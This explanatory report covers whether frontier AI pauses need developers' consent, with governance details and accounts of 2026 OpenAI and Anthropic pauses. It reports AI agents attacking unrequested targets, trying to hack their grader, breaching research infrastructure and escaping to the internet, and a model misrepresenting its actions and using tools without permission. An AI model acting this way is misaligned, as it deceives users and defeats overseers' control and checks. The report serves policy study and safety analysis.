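# Whether a pause in frontier AI development needs the consent of the people who build it

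## What a pause would stop and who the developers are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of training their successors. A small number of companies do that work, nearly all of them in the United States and China. Since 2023 scientists, politicians and, more recently, the companies' own chief executives have argued over whether the work should slow down or stop for a while. A separate dispute is whether anyone could bring about a pause against the wishes of the people who build the models. That depends first on what the work consists of, where somebody could interrupt it, and who those people are.

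### From chips to release

The developer of a frontier model, the company that trains it, first needs hardware. It buys or rents specialised chips by the tens of thousands, most of them from Nvidia, and runs them in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Outsiders can interfere at this stage without entering a laboratory. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggested in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times) that governments could limit the industry's access to the power and water that data centres need.

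The next step is the training run, which occupies many thousands of those chips for weeks or months. The model starts as an enormous set of more or less random numbers, called weights. The software feeds in a stretch of text, the model outputs a guess at the next word, and the software shifts the weights slightly so that the right word becomes more likely. After trillions of words, the model can write, translate and program. Engineers call this first run pretraining, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes it as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. It is also the cleanest place to stop, because until the run starts there is no new model for anyone to steal, misuse or lose control of. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stopped at this point when it postponed its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027, though it continued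 its smaller in-house research.

A freshly pretrained model can continue text well but is bad at following instructions. In later training, the developer has it attempt tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This is called reinforcement learning. Much of the work on alignment, which means making a model behave as its makers intend, also happens at this stage. Staff and outside assessors then test whether the model could, for instance, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

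AI models can be dangerous even while they are being tested. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recounted how, during testing in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. A rule that governed only sales to the public would have applied too late to prevent this.

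The developer's employees start using the model after testing, or sometimes before testing is finished, and their uses include building the next model. Release is the last stage. Some developers sell access and keep the weights private, so they can withdraw a model later. Others publish the weights, and then nobody can recall the copies.

Amodei wants a US law to apply at three of these moments. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), his proposal would require a developer to assess the risks when it starts to train a new frontier model, when it begins to use the model internally and when it releases the model, and would let the authorities block any of these steps. If a government blocked only releases, the developer would still have the finished model and could use it to develop a better one.

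### The companies and the people inside them

The argument is mostly about five American companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic; Google, which owns DeepMind; Meta; and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, formerly called xAI. Plaintiffs are suing the same five companies to halt AI development, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. In China the best-known developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, several of which publish their models' weights. In the Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why he regards a six-week delay as a large concession.

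"The developers" covers people who may want different things. A company acts through its chief executive and its board, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Shareholders own the company and expect a return. Researchers do the technical work. Some are employees, and others work at universities or institutes and have no say in any company's plans.

Anthropic in late 2026 shows how the interests of these groups can differ. Before it first sold shares to the public in November, raising $81.3 billion, it repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against commercial interest. Less than two weeks after the listing, Amodei announced the training delay. The shares rose that day but had slid the week before, so the movement is weak evidence of what shareholders think about slowing down.

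Staff disagree in both directions. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, cites reporting by a colleague at the news site Axios that some employees had come to expect humanity to hand authority over safely to superintelligent systems. Amodei rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI, and he disputed the reporting. The longer Chinese version of the UA.News article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned in September because he thought both companies were gambling with people's lives. If an executive agreed to a pause, an outsider would learn little from that about what either camp would do next.

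### Pause, ban and pacing

A pause is a temporary stop to training or releasing models above a stated level of capability or computing power. The best-known request for one is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. OpenAI had recently released GPT-4, then its most powerful model. The signatories called on all laboratories to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by every key actor. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, audited by outsiders, while other AI research continued.

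The institute's page shows 31,810 signatures. The Decoder highlighted Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, a co-founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, along with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the language-model critic Gary Marcus. Three DeepMind researchers also signed, but their signatures did not commit the company.

No laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own frontier AI company that July. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from such weak models. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He has a point about alignment research, but the signatories had also asked for regulators, audits and liability rules, which lawmakers could have started on without stronger models.

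The letter's threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", was vague because it had no unit of measurement. In November 2026, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and miss the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The signatories first asked the companies to pause, and added that governments should impose a moratorium if a pause could not come quickly.

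A ban has no end date and lifts only when stated conditions hold. The Future of Life Institute organised a call for one in October 2025, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the political strategist Steve Bannon alongside the two men named in its headline. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. It would lift only once most scientists agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported going ahead. These conditions require the public's consent but not the companies'. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* criticises technology companies for going ahead without "guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO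 Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have since put forward a bill to ban superintelligence.

Pacing is the newest of the three terms and the least demanding. It means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve without stopping work. The standard example is Amodei's September essay, which says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with employee-like access inside each company; common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries; and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, saying that progress would stay rapid but should be slower than it could be. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept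 releasing top models through the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same month that it delayed its next training run.

In practice, pacing is harder to distinguish from a pause than the definitions suggest, especially when the slowdown is large. UA.News called Anthropic's delay a pause in its headline, although Amodei had rejected pausing in the essay that announced the delay. Amodei also ranks international agreements by difficulty, and the hardest is one he calls "full pacing, or even 'pause'", in which governments would substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

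### Recursive self-improvement

Most of the proposals of 2026 are aimed at recursive self-improvement, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark define in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) as an AI system autonomously designing and developing its own successor. No system can do that yet. Amodei also uses the term more loosely, to mean that existing models do a growing share of the work on each new model, which he thinks has already begun. People therefore now tend to add the word "full" when they mean the version without human involvement. The fear is that each better model will speed up work on the next, until people can no longer examine one generation before another replaces it.

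Favaro and Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026. In an experiment published in April 2026, the company gave a team of Claude agents an open research question, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap each team closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, with roughly $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

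Humans still seem to be needed to choose what to work on. Anthropic also asked its models for a better next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path, and the best model's suggestion beat the human's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. All of these figures come from a company describing its own product, and another Claude model judged the last comparison. Outside academics are more skeptical. Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology describing the big companies as jumping on a "hype train".

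Amodei's proposed remedy applies to internal use, the stage between testing and release. When a model is much more capable than its predecessors, its developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. Customers might not notice the wait. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version, during which its staff may still use the new model for safety and security research.

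### The position in December 2026

The heads of the leading American developers now say they favour slowing down, but most reject a full stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop the technology first and that its benefits are large, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. His position is harder to reconcile than it looks with a piece Anthropic published in June, in which Favaro and Clark wrote that the world should have the option of a temporary pause and that they expected Anthropic to join one if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that "it is imperative to continue building smarter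 AI" and propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities.

Others think this goes too far or not far enough. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, does not accept that the industry needs to slow down. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Lifland would have the work resume only if the negotiations failed, and then as slowly as competition allows.

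No US law requires a developer to slow down or stop. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes American AI legislation as largely stalled, with President Trump dismissive of regulation, although Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their 2026 delays themselves and can reverse them. The 2023 signatories assumed that governments could step in if the laboratories declined. Can anyone slow or stop frontier AI without the agreement of the companies and researchers who build it, and should anyone try?

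## What it means to say that developers' consent is required

People who say that frontier AI development cannot stop without the developers' consent may mean at least four things. A lawyer may mean that no public authority can lawfully order a developer to stop unless the developer agrees. One valid statute or court order would refute this claim. An engineer is more likely to mean that a stop forced on unwilling developers would fail because somebody would keep training models above the permitted level. Whether that is true depends on how easily objectors could hide or move the work and on how long the stop has to last, since a measure that holds for six months may not hold for ten years.

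Some people who say developers' consent is required are making an epistemic claim, that nobody outside the companies knows enough to judge when a stop is justified. This would be false if outsiders with full access to the models judged as accurately as the developers do. The moral claim is that a stop without the developers' agreement would be illegitimate even if it were lawful and it worked. No experiment can settle the moral claim, but one can check its principle against similar cases, such as a regulator telling a drug company to halt a trial.

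Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. If a parliament passed a valid law that nobody managed to enforce, the legal claim would be false and the practical claim true. Even if the epistemic claim is true today, it does not give developers a veto, because a government could make them hand over what they know and then decide for itself. Under all four claims, consent is necessary, but it may not be sufficient. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI could all agree to stop while DeepSeek kept training.

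### What counts as consent

Philosophers have mostly studied consent to explain why citizens should obey governments. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, A. John Simmons (1979) defines it as deliberately and voluntarily giving another person a special right to act where normally only you are free to act. Consenting also obliges you not to interfere when they use that right. By this definition, Anthropic's postponed training run involved no consent. Anthropic made a decision about its own chips, gave nobody else a right over them, and can change its mind. A developer that consented to a pause would have given up the freedom to resume when it liked.

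The definition also separates consent from compliance, which is obeying an order whether or not one agrees with it. Consultation is also weaker than consent. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) uses the term "veto player" for a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. He does not count the upper houses of the British and Austrian parliaments, because the lower house can eventually overrule them. A developer that can only comment on a draft order, or delay it for a few months, is likewise not a veto player.

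Tsebelis recognises that some people have a veto in practice without having one on paper. His example is the chair of the US Senate's armed services committee, who blocked a nomination by President Bush and a policy of President Clinton. A chip supplier, or a team of engineers whom a company could not replace, might have such a veto over AI. That would support the claim that a pause needs their consent in practice, but not the claim that the law requires it.

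Expert endorsement is also different from developers' consent. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for work that led to modern AI, wants a ban on superintelligence. His support is evidence about the risk, but he does not run an AI company and cannot consent on Google's behalf. Neither could the three DeepMind researchers who signed the 2023 letter.

Silence is the hardest sign of consent to interpret. Simmons imagines a chairman who tells his board that next week's compulsory meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks, so they have all consented. Simmons thinks silence counts as consent only under five conditions. The directors must know that he is asking for their consent. They must have a reasonable time to object and know how to do so. It must be clear when that time ends. Objecting must be reasonably easy, and the consequences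 must not be too bad for them. If a director could object only by resigning and losing company benefits, silence would not be consent.

Many AI researchers may be in that director's position. Jacob Coxon showed his disagreement with Anthropic by leaving. If leaving is the only effective form of dissent, nobody can infer from the silence of those who stayed that they accept the company's pace or would accept a pause.

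### "We will if they will"

Some executives offer conditional consent, agreeing to stop only if named others verifiably stop too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took roughly this position at Davos in January 2026. He said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit, according to the British peer Lord Hunt in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. Anthropic's statement in June was similar.

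Five companies could each sincerely be willing to stop if the others did, and still none of them would. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, would each be waiting for the other. Their position is equally consistent with all of them stopping and all of them carrying on, so something else has to get them to stop, such as a signing date, an inspector or a law.

A law that binds all the named parties can meet the condition by itself. A company that refuses to stop alone might therefore welcome an order that also stopped its rivals, and it would be odd to say that order went against its wishes. Hassabis, however, included other countries in his condition, and an act of Congress cannot bind developers in China.

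Remarks of this kind also probably don't count as consent. Simmons distinguishes consenting from behaving in a way that suggests you would consent if asked. Only actual consent creates an obligation, and nobody could hold DeepMind to what its chief executive said he would advocate. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, committed to even less in November 2026. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him as writing that a good future probably requires the whole industry to depart from its "default path", but he did not say what Meta would stop doing.

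### Four cases

If a company's executives and board agree to a pause but most of its researchers object, the company has still consented, because the executives and board act for it. The researchers' objection matters to whether the pause would work in practice. They could not continue the training run themselves, because the company controls the chips, but if many of them left for a rival that was still training, the pause might only move the work there.

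If the researchers want to stop and the board refuses, the company has not consented. But the board would find it awkward to rely on the epistemic claim, since the people who know the models best disagree with the board. The researchers could also refuse to work. If enough of them did, the training run would stop without the company's consent or any government involvement.

In the third case, four of the five American developers agree to pause and one does not. Simmons writes in *Consent* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) that a majority's authority over us seems to depend on our having agreed beforehand to accept majority rule. On that view, the fifth company can carry on unless it had earlier promised to accept a vote. If the others agreed only on condition that all five stop, its refusal releases the other four.

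Finally, a government orders a stop and all five developers comply under protest, without consenting. The legal claim is false if the courts uphold the order, and the practical claim is false if training actually stops. The epistemic claim could still be true, because a government can stop something without knowing whether it should.

The moral claim that an order to stop training is illegitimate without the developers' consent could also be defended, but its defenders have to explain why the same is not true of the tax code, to which the developers never consented either. Simmons concludes that very few citizens have ever consented to their government, even tacitly.

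Something close to the fourth case happened in the first half of 2026. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, which forced the company to disable both. This shows that a company can comply without consenting, but it is only weak evidence about whether a government could stop a training run, because the order concerned the use of finished models. Even if Anthropic had kept quiet, Simmons would not count its silence as consent if the alternative was a serious penalty.

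### Unanimity and majority rule

If a stop does need the developers' agreement, the number who must agree matters a great deal. Suppose that a stop is the right decision, and that each of five developers independently has a 20% chance of wrongly objecting. If all five must agree, the chance that the stop goes ahead is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so it is blocked about 67% of the time. Under majority rule, at least three developers would have to wrongly object to block it, and the chance of that is about 6%.

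Now suppose a stop is the wrong decision, and each of the five developers has a 20% chance of wrongly agreeing to it. Under unanimity, the stop would go ahead only if all five made that mistake, which would happen about 0.03% of the time. Under majority rule, it would go ahead about 6% of the time.

| Developers who must agree before all five stop | Chance that a justified stop fails | Chance that a mistaken stop goes ahead |
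|---|---|---|
| All five | 67% | 0.03% |
| At least four | 26% | 0.7% |
| At least three | 6% | 6% |
| Any one | 0.03% | 67% |

Unanimity protects very well against a mistaken stop but very poorly against failing to stop in time. If a stop is initially as likely to be right as wrong, unanimity beats majority rule only when a mistaken stop would do about eleven times as much harm as a missed one. Someone who believes that a pause would hand the future to a dictatorship might accept that ratio, but someone who fears human extinction will not.

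These figures assume that the developers' mistakes are independent, meaning that one developer being mistaken doesn't change the chance that another is. That is unlikely here, because the five companies build similar models, compete for the same customers and would all lose money by stopping. If they always made the same mistakes, the error rate would be 20% under every rule and there would be no point in asking more than one of them. Tsebelis makes a similar adjustment when he counts veto players, treating two chambers of parliament as one if the same parties hold the same shares of both.

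Shared incentives can also make each developer more likely to be wrong. If commercial pressure raised the chance of a wrong objection from 20% to 60%, majority rule would block a justified stop 68% of the time and unanimity 99% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that majority voting improves on individual judgment only when the voters are right more often than not. So the example supports majority rule over unanimity, but it gives no reason to restrict the vote to companies with a stake in the answer.

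### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study a closely related problem. Several agents can each take an action that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the action's value with a random error. Since one agent is enough to carry out the action, it happens if the most optimistic agent thinks it worthwhile. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide this is too risky, but one disagrees and releases the particles, which lowers the temperature.

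In their model, no agent is selfish or biased, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value of the action is −1, a single agent would mistake it for a good idea about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and it rises as the group grows.

The same thing happens in reverse when a plan needs everyone to take part, so that any one agent can block it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of Baldr, a dead god whom the goddess of the underworld will release if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he stays dead. They also mention the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

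When a pause needs every developer's consent, a developer that refuses spoils the joint plan and also takes a unilateral risk, because it keeps training while the others stop.

One remedy is for the objector to consider that its veto matters only when everybody else agrees. Suppose again that each of the five developers has a 20% chance of error, and that the stop was as likely to be right as wrong at the outset. Four votes in favour and one against are 64 times as likely if the stop is right as if it is wrong, so the lone objector should conclude that it is about 98% likely to be mistaken. This again assumes that the developers judge independently. If the other four had merely copied one another, their agreement would count for much less.

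Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage this sort of reasoning, so they also suggest simpler rules, such as holding a majority vote and accepting the result. They do not settle who should vote. If only those able to carry out the action can vote, the result may be skewed, because the vote excludes people who could have acquired the ability but decided the action was a bad idea. A vote among frontier AI developers would likewise leave out every scientist who thought the work too dangerous to join. Bostrom and colleagues also think that countries holding a vote might reasonably exclude one that would go ahead even if it lost, and the same could apply to a developer.

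Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their argument. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, even though most people with the same access would presumably have disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against them. They reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that other pressures to conform may have held people back too much in the past. They also think the problem is worse when nobody can undo the action. Society could have recovered if Ellsberg had been wrong, whereas the people who want to stop AI fear a permanent mistake.

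### Agreement to stop and agreement to resume

All of this assumes that training continues unless enough people agree to stop it. Tsebelis usually writes about changing the status quo, but he notes that "default solution" is the more accurate term, because the result of not reaching a decision may be worse than what came before. His correction is useful for AI because if the developers fail to agree, they will train more capable models and the status quo will change.

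Whose consent matters depends on whether development continues or stays stopped by default. Under the six-month pause that the 2023 signatories requested, developers had to agree to stop but could have resumed after six months without asking anyone. Amodei's proposed wait before a developer uses a much stronger model internally would also end automatically unless a regulator extended it. If training had already stopped and could restart only with everyone's agreement, one excessively cautious participant could prolong the stop.

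The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* would change the default for the most advanced systems from permission to prohibition. Its prohibition on developing superintelligence would end only with strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". It could begin without scientists' agreement but could not end without a consensus among them, however long that took. Developers could not veto its start or its end, although their researchers would presumably count among the scientists.

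By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Hinton and his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio signed, and so did five Nobel laureates, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that organised an earlier one-sentence warning about extinction, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Their range is good evidence that the worry has spread well beyond computer science, but it is not the scientific consensus the statement mentions, which would have to be that superintelligence is safe.

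At the same time, the Future of Life Institute released a poll of Americans in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarized the poll by saying that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. His claim goes further than the poll, because a person can want some regulation without opposing the race.

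Stuart Russell, who also signed, described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures, not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". His description is fair if developers could realistically meet the conditions, but otherwise the proposal would in effect be a ban.

The policy analyst Dean Ball raised a similar objection. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* quotes Ball as saying that he would have kept quiet if the statement had said never to build superintelligence. He worried about waiting until somebody proves it safe, because he could not see how existing research would continue in the meantime. Ball also thought that enforcing the prohibition would require a dangerously powerful global body. Sriram Krishnan, then an AI adviser at the White House, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

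Tegmark replied that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are much easier to implement. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the statement as a way for people to show they share a concern, so that they can then work out a plan. Mowshowitz, who signed, thinks it would hardly affect AI development for some years if sceptics are right that superintelligence is a long way off. These are reasonable defences of signing a statement, but they don't explain how a government would decide that a particular training run was likely to produce superintelligence, which a legislator would need to know.

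The prohibition could also do harm by lasting too long. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to a similar treaty proposal, points out that an AI able to design a deadly virus might also design the vaccine, and that a ban would prevent both. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met the two conditions. Adopting those technologies was a kind of public buy-in, but people mostly gave it after using them.

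The effect of the scientific condition depends on what "broad" means. Suppose that superintelligence had become safe to build, and that each of 1,000 scientists independently had an 80% chance of recognising this. About 800 would say so. If the law required 70% agreement, the prohibition would almost certainly end. If it required 90%, the prohibition would almost certainly continue even though the danger had passed. The signatories did not suggest a threshold or say who would measure agreement.

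## What one company can stop by itself, and who inside it decides

A developer can stop its own training runs and hold back its own models without anyone else's agreement. In September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation before acting on AI safety, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work more than once that year. The work they stopped and the work they continued give a fair idea of how much one company's consent can achieve.

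### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first stop was an emergency measure. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company discovered on 20 July that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the service it used for training that ran containers, which are sealed-off environments for running programs. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Then it checked the jobs one at a time and let the safe ones restart.

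The next stop was more deliberate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post of 18 August, describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the company's latest models meant for release. OpenAI called the halt because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. The halt seems to have ended by the time the public heard of it.

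Other work stayed on hold longer. OpenAI restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*, and many Astra jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and OpenAI did not say that it had stopped any pretraining. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimates uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

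In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but the Press Trust of India dates it to 20 September. The later date fits OpenAI's statement, reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause around 20 September. NDTV's date may be a typo for the 20th.

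OpenAI spent those 11 days attacking its own defences. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program. OpenAI fixed what they found and cut off frontier training's internet access. It had said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and it made that judgement itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, had meanwhile reported other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

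While training was still paused, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly finished product due in October. The decision was announced on 28 September, and Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes it to concerns raised by the company's own researchers. The model was more persistent than its predecessor, but it misrepresented its actions to users more often and used outside tools without asking permission. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, whereas Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, calls it a cancellation. Both words fit, because OpenAI dropped the release but kept the underlying model for further training. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the announcement.

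### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's first halt of the year came in the summer, when it stopped external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Anthropic decided to move its next pretraining run from November to January. Unlike all of OpenAI's pauses, this delay was not prompted by an incident or a credible concern that one had occurred, according to Amodei. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to make its model weights harder to steal and to improve alignment. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others, about 2% of its roughly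 5,300 employees. Some of them were senior technical leaders, so the percentage probably understates the effect on other projects.

Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another while testing continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. IANS and the Turkish agency Anadolu both confirm the 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successors, and both describe it as a trial. UA.News relays Anadolu's report in *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

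These stops are good evidence that a developer can interrupt any stage of its work, from pretraining to release, at short notice. Neither company has tried stopping for long enough to lose its competitive position, so the stops are much weaker evidence that a developer would do that. The longest stop may last little more than six weeks, a quarter of the time the 2023 signatories asked for.

### Who can order a stop

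Employees well below the chief executive can make some of these decisions. Under OpenAI's August rules, its monitoring software alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This lets engineers stop a job but not the company's development of the model.

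Decisions of that size belong to the chief executive, who answers to the board. At OpenAI, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the operating company's directors. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025, the foundation's safety and security committee can demand safety measures up to and including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. That is a smaller power than halting a training run. OpenAI's post about the August pause does not mention the committee, so the executives presumably did not need it in order to act.

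Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the board. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it could replace directors until it had a board that would. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston says the trust "kinda" elects most of the board, noting that its appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* Neither comes from AI research. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell is a former official in the Trump White House.

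Anthropic's seven founders hold most of the remaining power. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they own, through a separate company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and that any four of them can decide how to use it. Employees also have special shares that let them vote on a few matters, mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. After reading the share prospectus closely, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the trust tried to force a pause that both groups opposed, it would probably lose.

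Members of the public who bought shares in November have much less say. They can never outvote the founders, and Anthropic warned them that its structure may make it difficult to replace directors and managers (Jarvis, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*). So they cannot force or block a pause by voting.

Investors can sell their shares, though, and Anthropic has given them reasons to dislike a long pause. It told them that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). It has also agreed to pay for computing power whether it uses it or not. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, put these commitments at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most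 of it impossible to cancel. Spread evenly, the payments would be between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, which would cover two to three years of these payments without any revenue. Mowshowitz himself puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, which would reduce that to between one and two years.

A pause in training would not cut off revenue from models already on sale, at least at first, so a shortage of money cannot explain why a pause would have to end after six weeks. A more likely reason is that customers would leave for a rival with a better model. OpenAI faces less pressure from the stock market for now because it postponed its listing while it continued its safety work.

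### What a board may give up

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and so is OpenAI's operating company. The directors of an ordinary corporation are supposed to serve its shareholders. A public benefit corporation's board has to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose (prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company told investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities for this reason, even at a cost to them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares as a result.

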